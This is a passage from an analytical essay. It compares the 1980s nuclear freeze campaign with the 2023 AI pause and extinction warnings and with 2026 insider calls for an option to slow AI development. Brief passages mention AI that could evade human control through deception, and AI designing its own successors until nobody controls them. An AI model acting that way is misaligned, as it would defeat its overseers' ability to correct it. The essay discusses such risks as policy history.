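Randall Forsberg, a defense researcher in Massachusetts, proposed the freeze to a meeting of peace groups in December 1979. Several of the groups were already asking the United States to halt weapons production on its own. The historian Lawrence Wittner reports in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that she told them most Americans would agree with them if they asked both countries to stop. She explained in Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable* that the goal had to be "simple, effective and bilateral."

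Randall Forsberg's four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" came out in April 1980. She later explained that the freeze would end nuclear tests, the assembly of warheads, and the production of uranium and plutonium for weapons. It would also stop the testing, production and deployment of missiles and of new aircraft designed mainly to carry nuclear weapons. Each side could repair its existing weapons or replace them with the same model, and negotiated reductions would follow. According to *The Nuclear Freeze*, a chapter in a National Academies guide to arms control, nobody ever wrote an authoritative detailed text of the proposal.

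The idea spread through local votes before it reached Congress.

| Date | Who voted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 1980 | 62 towns in western Massachusetts | Passed in 59 |
| March 1982 | 180 Vermont town meetings | Passed in 159 |
| August 1982 | House of Representatives | Failed, 202 to 204 |
| September and November 1982 | Ten states | Passed in nine |
| May 4, 1983 | House, on an amended text | Passed, 278 to 149 |
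| October 31, 1983 | Senate | Set aside, 58 to 40 |

On June 12, 1982, nearly a million people rallied for the freeze in New York, the largest political demonstration the country had seen. The state referendums that autumn covered about a third of American voters. Across eleven polls in 1982 and 1983, support for a freeze averaged about 72%. But California's referendum passed by only 52% to 48% after both sides had campaigned hard, so some of the support in the polls may have been shallow.

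The House resolution of May 1983 was weaker than the campaign had hoped. It was non-binding, it left the two governments to decide "when and how" to freeze, and amendments would have ended the freeze if reductions did not follow by a deadline. Within weeks, some representatives who had voted for it also voted to fund the MX, a new missile that a freeze would have banned. In December 1983 the campaign changed tactics and asked Congress to cut off funds for testing new weapons if the Soviets also stopped testing. Members could no longer support both the freeze and the MX, and the campaign lost supporters in Congress.

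### What the specialists said against it

The Reagan administration and its allies argued that a freeze would lock in a Soviet lead, and the Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* called it "a false answer" to real problems. The Soviet Union had more and larger land-based missiles, and about 600 intermediate-range missiles that could hit America's allies, while NATO had nothing comparable in Europe. A freeze would also have stopped America from modernizing its bombers while Soviet air defenses kept improving.

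Forsberg's side replied that the two arsenals were roughly equal overall, since the United States had more warheads and more long-range bombers. They thought the new weapons were the greater danger. The MX missile was accurate enough to destroy Soviet missiles in their silos, so Soviet leaders might launch at the first sign of an attack, which could be a false alarm. In *The Nuclear Freeze*, the physicists Feiveson and von Hippel (1983) argued that the superpowers had to stop deploying such first-strike weapons immediately.

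Even people who had supported earlier treaties disagreed about whether a freeze could be verified. Many trusted satellites to count missile silos and seismometers to detect tests, but doubted that anyone could monitor the assembly of warheads or distinguish a nuclear-armed fighter plane from an ordinary one. They expected inspections thorough enough to check these things to be too intrusive for either government to accept.

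In *Bilateral nuclear-weapon freeze*, her 1982 Scientific American article, Forsberg argued that a complete freeze would be easier to verify than a partial one. If a treaty allows each side 50 new missiles a year, inspectors have to count them, but if it allows none, a single new missile is a violation. Her allies added that small-scale cheating would hardly matter, because each side already had 20,000 to 30,000 warheads. A secret factory making 100 a year would take two years to add 1% to an arsenal of 20,000. This is a good reason to worry less about small-scale cheating, but it doesn't help inspectors detect it.

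Specialists also worried that the campaign would make more modest agreements less likely. In 1979 negotiators had finished SALT II, a treaty limiting missiles and bombers, but the Senate had never approved it. Some of the treaty's supporters feared that a freeze would take years to negotiate and that people who had been promised a quick halt would lose interest in anything less. Campaigners replied that diplomats had already worked out many of the pieces and that the Soviet Union had endorsed the idea, as it did formally at the United Nations in October 1983. Reagan never opened talks on a freeze, so neither side's view was tested.

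Other SALT supporters shared these doubts but endorsed the freeze anyway because they thought it would push Reagan to return to negotiations. When advocates of an AI treaty accuse pessimists of causing failure, they rarely allow for people who doubt a proposal but support it because they think asking for it will help.

Criticism of the freeze seems to have had little effect on the public. Robert McFarlane, who became Reagan's national security adviser, organized a campaign against the freeze from spring 1982 to late spring 1983 and told senior officials to make at least four public appearances each within 30 days. Average support in the polls was almost the same in 1982 and 1983. The officials clearly didn't turn the public against the freeze, though support might have risen without their efforts.

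### From a worried memo to a treaty

The freeze campaign did not start Reagan's arms talks. According to the State Department (2021), his administration renamed the strategic talks the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START) in the summer of 1981, months before the freeze reached Congress. European governments facing huge protests at home were also pressing for talks on the missiles that NATO planned to deploy in 1983. Reagan recalled that European opinion made his secretary of state, Alexander Haig, want negotiations soon (quoted in an excerpt from Wittner's 2003 book, published on the History News Network). In November 1981, Reagan offered the "zero option," under which NATO would cancel its new missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own intermediate-range ones.

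The American campaign's influence is easiest to document in the spring of 1982. Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced their freeze resolution on March 10. In April, Haig told Reagan that he needed a dramatic proposal "to reverse the momentum of the peace movement." That month Reagan began saying in public that nobody could win a nuclear war. The State Department's *Editorial Note* lists his meetings with the National Security Council on April 21 and May 3. He then announced his START proposal on May 9. Under the proposal, each side would cut its ballistic missile warheads by at least a third, to equal levels, and keep no more than half of the remainder on land.

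This was less even-handed than it sounded. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), which draws on declassified records and quotes Haig's advice, gives American estimates of where each side kept its strategic warheads in 1980. Land-based missiles carried 75% of Soviet warheads and 24% of American ones, submarines carried 20% and 50%, and bombers carried the rest. If each side had 100 warheads on ballistic missiles, divided in those proportions, about 79 of the Soviet warheads would be on land, but only 32 of the American ones. A cut of one third would leave each side with 67, of which at most 33 could be on land. The Soviets would have to scrap 46 land-based warheads, while the Americans could keep all of theirs and make the whole cut at sea.

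The proposal nevertheless helped Reagan at home. In August the House rejected the freeze by two votes and instead backed a freeze *after* deep cuts to equal levels, which the Congressional Research Service (1982) describes as close to a proposal Reagan had endorsed.

Congress had more influence over weapons spending. In December 1982 it withheld production money for the MX. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, credited the freeze campaign for this and wrote that no modern president had lost a vote on a major weapon before. To get the missile funded, the administration had to convince moderate members that it was serious about arms control. Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that this made its negotiating positions more flexible, and notes that Congress eventually paid for only 50 missiles. *Negotiating Primacy* judges the concessions mostly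 cosmetic and calls the 1983 deal that rescued the MX a crucial victory over the freeze movement.

The campaign may also have encouraged a new weapons program. In March 1983 Reagan announced research into a space-based shield against missiles, the Strategic Defense Initiative. Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* quotes a letter Edward Teller sent Reagan in the summer of 1982, recommending the technology as "a uniquely effective reply" to freeze supporters. Maar thinks the shield took away much of the campaign's momentum, since Reagan could also promise to end the nuclear threat. A dispute over the shield helped prevent an agreement at the Reykjavik summit in 1986.

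Reagan's tone toward the Soviet Union changed most noticeably on January 16, 1984. Ten months after calling it an "evil empire," he gave a speech about the two countries' common interest in avoiding war and imagined a Soviet couple and an American couple talking about their children. Wittner connects the speech to the protests in Europe. Reagan's pollster, Richard Wirthlin, recalled that fear of nuclear war was "a huge vulnerability" in that year's election.

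But by January the Senate had rejected the freeze, and the campaign was fading from the news. Other events had also alarmed Reagan. He wrote that *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, had left him "greatly depressed." Beth Fischer's *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) stresses a NATO exercise in November 1983 that some Soviet officials apparently thought might be preparation for war. Reagan himself said that rearmament had put the United States in its strongest position in years to deal with Moscow.

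The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty grew out of the zero option. Thomas Graham, an American arms-control official, later said the administration had made the offer so that the negotiations would fail and the missiles would be deployed. Other officials denied this, but the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, wrote that she had gone along with it hoping the Soviets would never accept. In February 1987 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev dropped his demand that any deal on these missiles also limit the space shield. Secretary of State George Shultz concluded that backing out now would be "political dynamite." Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty that December.

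Several people who backed the zero option expected it to fail, and some wanted it to. Their expectation did not prevent the treaty, because they had made the proposal in public and could not easily withdraw the offer once a new Soviet leader accepted it.

### Who deserves the credit?

Wittner gives much of the credit to the antinuclear movements. He interviewed McFarlane and other officials, read Reagan's and Shultz's memoirs, and used notes that Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev took at Politburo meetings. In the notes for February 1987, Gorbachev describes his concession on the missiles as a response to world public opinion. The notes are better evidence than his later public praise for antiwar groups, because he had reason to flatter those groups. At a Wilson Center event, a former editor of the State Department's documentary history and a retired arms negotiator broadly agreed with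 Wittner's account but disputed important points.

Jeffrey Knopf argues in *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (1998) that scholars overlook protest because they treat domestic politics only as an obstacle to agreement or assume that the public merely reacts to its leaders. In a book published the same year, he quotes David Gergen, Reagan's communications director, recalling that many in the White House saw the freeze as "a dagger pointed at the heart" of the defense program. David Meyer's *A Winter of Discontent* (1990), written before the Reagan Library opened its files, also credits the campaign with influence but emphasizes how politicians absorbed it.

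Maar later used those files. In one 1982 memo, an aide to the White House chief of staff advised adopting the word "freeze" to co-opt the movement. Such memos show that officials took the campaign seriously, which memoirs written years later cannot prove. They also show that the officials wanted to outmaneuver the campaign rather than do what it asked.

George H. W. Bush gave the opposite account in 1992, saying that the government had ignored "the nuclear freeze crowd" and that "peace through strength" had worked. The historian John Lewis Gaddis likewise credited Reagan's strategy. Wittner replies that Gorbachev, Chernyaev and the Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin all denied that American power had intimidated them. Even if they were right, the build-up could have mattered by giving the United States something to trade. In 1981 Reagan was asking the Soviets to scrap missiles they had already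 deployed in exchange for American ones that did not yet exist. By 1987 the American missiles were in Europe, and both sides had missiles to give up. If the two countries had adopted a freeze in 1982, NATO would never have deployed the American missiles, and the Soviets would have had less reason to scrap theirs.

Other accounts emphasize the leaders. Paul Lettow's *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005) uses interviews and declassified records to argue that Reagan had long hated nuclear weapons. And it is hard to imagine a treaty in 1987 without Gorbachev, since the previous Soviet leadership had walked out of the talks in 1983. *Negotiating Primacy* doubts that the American side changed much, arguing that American negotiators kept seeking an advantage and that the START treaty of 1991 largely gave them one.

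The evidence for the freeze campaign's influence is therefore weaker for later events. Haig's memo links the campaign directly to the timing of the 1982 proposal, and the votes in Congress link it to the delay and shrinking of the MX program. By 1984 it was one of several pressures on Reagan. Its part in the 1987 treaty was mostly indirect, and the movement in Europe, where the missiles were based, probably mattered more.

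The specialists who said that no freeze would happen were right, but that did not settle whether the campaign was worth the effort. The earlier test for whether an effort is worth making, (*q* − *p*) × *V* > *C*, counts only the value of the agreement that people ask for. If *W* is the value of everything else the effort changes, the test becomes

(*q* − *p*) × *V* + *W* > *C*.

A campaign with no chance of getting its treaty can still pass if *W* is large. But *W* can also be negative, as the supporters of SALT II feared.

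### Did an extreme demand help the moderate ones?

A campaign can have side effects through what sociologists call the radical flank effect. Haines, in *Radical Flank Effects*, defines it as the help or harm that a movement's radicals do to the reputation and effectiveness of its moderates. Radicals may make the moderates look reasonable by comparison or make the whole movement look dangerous. The popular version of the Overton window relies on the helpful effect.

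This effect is hard to measure in real movements because radicals sometimes turn to extreme methods just when moderates are gaining support. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments that avoid this problem. Participants read about one activist group and then about a second, moderate group whose description never changed. The experimenters randomly varied whether the first group had a moderate or radical agenda, and whether it used moderate or radical tactics.

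The first experiment, with 1,116 Americans, was about animal rights. In the second, 1,656 people read about a climate group that wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. The group either held marches and teach-ins or damaged company property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. The table shows average support for the moderate group, whose description stayed the same throughout. The agenda figures are simple averages of the published results.

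| | First group's tactics: moderate / radical | First group's agenda: moderate / radical |
|---|---|---|
| Animal rights (7-point scale) | 5.01 / 5.25 | 5.11 / 5.15 |
| Climate (100-point scale) | 69.3 / 73.2 | 71.0 / 71.5 |

Radical tactics by the first group made the second, moderate group more popular. The effect was small, about *d* = 0.14 in both experiments. An average person who had read about radical tactics would support the moderate group more than about 56% of those who had read about moderate tactics did. A radical agenda had no clear effect on support for the moderate group, and it made the first group much less popular. In the animal-rights experiment, average support for the first group was 2.53 out of 7 when its agenda was radical and 4.46 when it was moderate. These results give a researcher little reason to demand a permanent ban on AI just to make a slowdown look moderate.

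The design probably made a helpful effect easier to find. Participants read about the two groups back to back, which makes a contrast more noticeable, and no politician told them that the groups were really the same. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They also found no change in support for the movements' broader goals, even though support for the moderate group rose.

Other experiments have had mixed results. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues showed 485 people a made-up news article about a campaign over university catering, and showed 455 people an article about fracking. Radicals increased support for the moderates in the first study, but in the second their only effect was to reduce their own support. The Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six experiments by Willer, Feinberg and Chloe Kovacheff in which extreme protests made people identify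 less with the cause.

The freeze is a poor example of a radical flank. It used petitions, referendums and a peaceful rally, and most Americans supported what it asked for. Forsberg had deliberately dropped the unpopular demand that the United States stop alone. Reagan tried to make the campaign look radical by claiming in November 1982 that "foreign agents" had helped start it, but the FBI found no evidence that the Soviets directed or manipulated it.

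The campaign also influenced the government because officials feared losing votes in Congress and in the next election, not because a freeze made arms talks seem reasonable by comparison. The Federation of American Scientists' *Reagan Administration Confronts the Freeze and a Rising Popular Consciousness* (April 1982) predicted that legislators who opposed the freeze could suffer at the polls. Freeze supporters later claimed a net gain of 20 to 30 House seats that year, but a deep recession also hurt Reagan's party.

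The freeze came closest to acting as a radical flank in the Senate, where many members considered it extreme. Several moderates proposed a "build-down," under which each side would retire two old warheads for every new one. After the Senate set the freeze aside in October 1983, the sponsors of the build-down offered it as a proposal that opponents of the freeze could support, and it survived a procedural vote by 84 to 13. But this was an easy vote because the sponsors had agreed to withdraw the proposal afterward, and Reagan had already put a version of it into his START position.

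## Did the 2023 warnings widen the range of AI policies governments would consider?

Like the freeze campaign, the pause letter of March 2023 failed to bring about the policy it called for. But within eight months the US government had ordered companies to report their largest training runs, and 28 countries, including China, had agreed that AI could cause catastrophic harm. The letter and the extinction statement of May 2023 may have contributed to these changes, as may the public release of ChatGPT four months before the letter.

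### From a laugh to a summit

On March 30, 2023, a reporter asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether the government would regulate AI as the letter's signatories wanted. Jean-Pierre pointed to the administration's October 2022 "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights." The reporter then quoted a MIRI expert's warning that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die," and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. She and others in the room laughed, according to the White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023).

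The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* later described her as laughing at the idea of extinction. The transcript is more ambiguous, because she was also teasing the reporter about his delivery, and a moment later she said the administration was taking AI "very seriously." But she ended by thanking him for the drama, and she never said whether the warning might be right.

On May 16 a Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and the scientist Gary Marcus. Altman suggested that the government license and test models above a capability threshold. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Senator Richard Durbin said he could not recall large companies pleading with senators to regulate them before.

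The senators hardly discussed extinction. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, quoted Altman's old remark that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Josh Hawley's list of dangers covered unemployment, privacy, manipulation and elections. Late in the hearing, Marcus observed that they had barely mentioned long-term risk.

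In Britain, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on May 24. Their joint statement, in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), listed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats." Six days later the same three executives signed the extinction statement. STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI* reported that Sunak shared it online and said the government was "looking very carefully" at the matter. He was still cautious in June, speaking first of jobs and misuse when asked whether he believed in an existential risk, according to The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation*.

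By the autumn, leaders were quoting the statement. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read it to the European Parliament on September 13 (von der Leyen (2023), in *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*). Sunak (2023) also quoted it on October 26, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, and warned that in the most extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. He told people not to lose sleep over this risk, but announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models. The United States announced its own institute within a week.

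President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30. It assigned more than 100 specific actions to over 50 federal bodies, according to *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024). It required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about training runs, security measures and safety test results. Its definition of a dangerous model included one that could evade human control through deception. Until officials set a new threshold, the reporting rule applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Federal Register, 2023).

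Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report them. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. These limits were weak by the standards of people who want a treaty, because a company could have reached 100 times the ceiling in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement before it had to notify the American government.

Sunak's summit took place at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, 28 countries and the European Union recognized that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm," including unintended harm. They named problems of control among the causes. They promised to cooperate on research and meet again, but accepted no binding obligations.

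The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 to regulate particular uses of AI, such as hiring. The final Act, which became law in 2024, also has rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Developers of the most powerful ones must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

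### What politicians still would not consider

The table compares what governments were doing or proposing at the start and end of 2023.

| Policy | January 2023 | December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests of new models by a specialized government institute | No such institute | Britain and the United States creating institutes |
| Reports to the US government on large training runs | No general rule | An executive order |
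| Summits on catastrophic AI risk | None | One held and more planned |
| A pause | No major government in favor | No major government in favor |
| A binding treaty to limit AI capabilities | No major government in favor | No major government in favor |

Even the ideas that succeeded were adopted in mild form. Sunak wanted to ensure that AI systems were safe before their release, but his institute had no legal power to block a release. He also said that Britain would not "rush to regulate," which was little change from the spring, when *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (Hayward, 2023) described the government as "keenly light touch." The Council of Europe opened a binding AI treaty for signature in 2024, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not cap AI capabilities.

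At the Senate hearing, senators rejected a pause mainly because they thought it would not work. Blumenthal said that the world would not wait and that America's adversaries were moving ahead. Cory Booker said, "There will be no pause," because no body existed to enforce one. Marcus told Booker that he agreed, and explained that he had signed the pause letter to draw attention to the problems and to encourage work on trustworthy AI.

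The exchange is a strong example of what Leahy and Gabe complain about. Senators were discussing a pause, and a man who had publicly called for one told them it was unrealistic. He probably didn't change the outcome, since Blumenthal and Booker had just given their own reasons for rejecting a pause. But he made it easier for them to drop the subject without explaining what it would take to build an enforcement body or whether China would accept the same limits.

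Altman responded differently to a similar doubt when Durbin asked how any international body could gain authority over AI developers everywhere. He conceded that calling for one "sounds naive," but argued that it could work because the International Atomic Energy Agency was a precedent and the United States had leverage over the supply of chips. An expert can admit that an idea sounds impractical without encouraging politicians to drop it. But Altman had a motive for being selective. He opposed the six-month pause, which would have stopped his company from training more powerful models, and supported international standards, which might not have.

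Some people who badly wanted governments to act were unimpressed by the year's progress. In *How much to update on recent AI governance moves?*, a dialogue from late 2023, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said that governments were setting up many institutions to measure AI but that nothing concrete had happened. He still thought regulation might give humanity another ten years. Nate Soares of MIRI replied that governments had given the issue more "lip-service" than he predicted, which perhaps doubled humanity's chances, "from ~0% to ~0%." He compared the new institutes to the Uranium Committee, the slow American body that preceded the Manhattan Project. Such committees only sometimes turn into serious efforts.

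### Would ChatGPT have been enough?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and GPT-4 in mid-March 2023. Hawley told the Senate hearing that it could not have happened a year earlier, because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness." He was probably right. The pause letter was partly a reaction to GPT-4, and it would have attracted much less notice without a product that millions of people were using.

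But ChatGPT's release explains why politicians paid attention to AI better than it explains which dangers they addressed. A chatbot that writes essays and invents facts gives a politician reasons to worry about schools, jobs and elections, which were largely the worries senators raised in May. It gives much less reason to write deception and loss of human control into an executive order. Somebody had to connect the chatbot to those dangers, and the experts who issued warnings did so most visibly.

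In October 2023, Sunak argued that leaders had a responsibility to act when so many of the biggest AI developers warned of these risks. This is unusually direct evidence that the warnings influenced policy, because he cited them as a reason and then announced a policy. But he also wanted Britain to lead on AI, and a summit and an institute served that ambition whether or not AI was likely to cause extinction.

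Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, gave a more mixed account. He told the Associated Press that demonstrations of fake images and cloned voices had impressed and alarmed Biden, and that Biden found more to worry about after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain. A president who meets an idea in briefings, newspapers and a film within a few months may not know which of them persuaded him, though it would be silly to credit the order to the film alone.

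The British and American governments had both started using the language of existential risk before the May statement came out, which limits how much the statement can explain. The British government mentioned existential threats six days before it. By then the White House had also published a research plan that called for work on the "existential risk" of artificial general intelligence, though the Center for AI Safety's newsletter presents the plan alongside reactions to its statement. The pause letter or private meetings with the companies could have prompted both governments to use this language.

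Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google may also have widened the range of policies governments would consider. He left in early May so that he could speak more freely about the dangers of AI, and newspapers around the world covered it. An effect from his departure would be evidence that expert warnings matter, but it is also a serious rival explanation for any change credited to the open letters. One famous scientist giving up his job may persuade more ministers than 30,000 signatures do, and he spoke out between the two letters, so their effects are hard to separate from his.

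Lobbying by companies helps explain which policies governments chose. Executives had direct access to Sunak, and his institute depended on companies agreeing to share their models. Tests, reports and summits all allowed training to continue. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, observed at the time of the Senate hearing that Altman gave no sign of slowing down. In the institute's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Urges AI Regulation in Senate Hearing*, she says it is ironic that people voice concern about harms while rapidly releasing the systems.

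However, companies did not always get what they asked for. Altman proposed licensing, but neither Biden nor Sunak adopted it. Time reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied in Europe to keep general-purpose systems out of the AI Act's strictest category while Altman was calling for regulation elsewhere.

Of these cases, the AI Act is the one best explained by laws already in progress. European governments adopted their common position on it on December 6, 2022 (Council of the EU, 2022, *General Approach on AI Act*), a week after ChatGPT's release and months before either letter. That draft already covered general-purpose systems. According to *A new approach to regulating AI* (2022), from the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, it would not have applied the rules for high-risk AI to them directly. A later measure would have specified how those rules should apply, after a detailed impact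 assessment.

So Europe would probably have regulated general-purpose AI in some form without any warning about extinction. The final Act added to the draft an extra set of duties for the most powerful models. Its preamble says that "international approaches" have identified risks from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent," a phrase that also appears in the Bletchley Declaration. The summit therefore seems to have influenced at least the Act's description of the danger, and the May statement had influenced how Sunak presented the summit. It is harder to say whether the summit changed any of the duties, because members of the European Parliament were already working on rules for large models in the spring.

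Similar caution applies to the American order. Jean-Pierre said in March that the administration already had a comprehensive process under way, so an order on AI was likely. The warnings may have influenced the order's provisions on powerful models more than the decision to issue it.

Quotations from a few prominent politicians can't settle whether the warnings had this effect. A better test would be to count how often legislators in several countries mentioned extinction or loss of control each week from late 2022. A steady rise after ChatGPT's release would suggest that the product caused the change, while sudden jumps after the letter, Hinton's departure or the statement would suggest that the warnings did. Mentions would also have to stay high after the jumps, since legislators could bring up a headline once and then forget it.

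### Did talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Considering more policies against one danger could leave less attention for others. Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, raised this objection within days of the pause letter. She and three researchers who had written a well-known paper with her on the dangers of language models said the letter ignored harms already under way. They named the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted rules that made companies disclose what they had built and answer for its effects.

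On the day the extinction statement came out, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that other dangers from AI were as important and much more urgent. They wrote that reckless or malicious people would use AI to do harm long before an AI system could go rogue. They thought the greatest danger came from people who use technology to accumulate power and wealth, a description that fit several of the signatories. Rules designed for future rogue AI might strengthen those people's position.

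Lazar and colleagues also argued that if today's systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among the signatories should shut down their data centers at once. If the danger was further off, in their view, harms that were already happening deserved priority. Someone can reasonably reject both options, because a distant danger may need years of preparation. But it is harder to dismiss their last point, that people have little reason to trust a government with more powerful AI if it hasn't learned to control existing systems.

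The journal Nature soon took up the objection, publishing an editorial in June 2023 that urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public should judge extreme risks, disputes the editorial. The House of Lords also warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out catastrophe, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

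Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the objection in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

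Reading about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause it by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If this distracted them from present harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen compared with the control group's. The table shows the effect on each rating when Hoes and Gilardi first measured it and when they measured it again in the third experiment.

| Rating of AI's immediate harms | First result | Repeat |
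|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the fall in perceived impact fits the objection, and it disappeared in the repeat, which had more participants. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many at the usual 5% level would produce three or four apparent effects by chance alone. After they corrected for this, the fall was just short of statistical significance, and the only clear change in the table was the first rise in capability, which goes against the objection. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

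This is good evidence that a reader can worry about both. It is weaker evidence about the people Gebru and Lazar were addressing. A minister has limited staff and a newspaper has one front page, so attention to extinction can displace attention to biased hiring software. The experiments couldn't detect that, because the control group read nothing. They also measured concern immediately after reading and did not track what governments spent or which experts they consulted.

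Governments' actions in 2023 give the objection mixed support. The Bletchley summit focused on the most advanced models, and Britain funded a taskforce on them but declined to pass new laws on everyday uses of AI. But Biden's order also covered civil rights, workers and privacy, and the AI Act kept its rules for hiring and policing. At the Senate hearing, Altman said that most of the time had been spent on current risks.

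Campaigners may have a different reason to talk about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public mobilization. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rose when the messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health. If that holds outside a survey, the extinction argument that persuaded Sunak to hold a summit may be a poor way to get people to protest.

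### What lasted after 2024

President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after it was issued (CounselStack, *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*). A new order required officials to review everything the government had done under the old one (Federal Register, 2025). In February, the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration at the next big AI summit, in Paris. Later that year, both countries removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes.

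Companies changed their message too. In May 2025, two years after proposing licensing, Altman joined other executives at a Senate hearing in urging a hands-off approach, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. Fortune (2025) described the hearing as all about winning the global race.

The European rules for general-purpose models began to apply that August because they were law and no single leader could cancel them. The institutes kept testing models under their new names. In September California passed a law requiring large developers to publish their safety plans, with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as Biden's order. A change in what leaders are willing to say can evidently be reversed at the next election, but by then it may have produced a law, a staff of experts or a threshold that other legislators can copy.

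## What followed when AI company insiders asked for a way to slow down?

The companies' message changed again in 2026, when some of the people who build the most capable AI systems began asking governments for a way to slow down. They included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had called a slowdown impossible in January. If insiders' pessimism had been the main thing holding governments back, this public reversal should have visibly changed what governments did. By early December, Washington and Beijing had agreed to talk about AI risks and American companies had signed a set of safety promises, but no government had agreed to a slowdown.

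### An option to pause

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June essay by Marina Favaro and the company's co-founder Jack Clark, argued that AI systems might soon design their own successors. By May, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its software. In one regular test, a model has to speed up a small training program. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a 4-times speedup. People were still better at choosing which problems to work on. Favaro and Clark worried that if AI took over that job too, small flaws in today's models could compound with each generation until nobody controlled the models.

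Favaro and Clark argued that everyone would benefit from "the option to slow or temporarily pause" the most advanced development. For a pause to have much effect, several well-funded laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it, and who decides. Favaro and Clark acknowledged that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, that a laboratory that cheated might take the lead, and that the inspection systems for earlier treaties took decades to build. Anthropic could pause alone immediately, but they thought this would mostly change which company was in front.

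The essay also said that Anthropic expected it would slow down or pause if a working verification system existed and the other leading developers verifiably did the same. This was looser than the pledges that take effect at a fixed number of signatures, because the essay didn't name the developers who would have to join, and "we expect that we would" is a forecast, which is weaker than a promise.

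Clark told CNN that he was in a car with a gas pedal and no brake pedal, according to Quartz (2026). Much of the coverage presented Anthropic's request for a way to slow down as a demand to do so. In *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune that the company was urging an industrywide pause. The title of the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) gave the same impression. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* devoted a section to why the race can't slow down, and called the proposal an extremely complex process of arms control. That is a fair objection to starting a pause now, but a weaker one to researching how a pause might work, which is what Anthropic had said it would do.

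Some readers suspected a commercial motive. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the company had reportedly filed to go public days earlier, at a valuation near $1 trillion. A joint pause would also tend to preserve the leader's advantage, and the remark about a lone pause suggests that Favaro and Clark thought Anthropic was ahead. Rivals therefore had some reason to discount the offer.

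### 1,171 signatures

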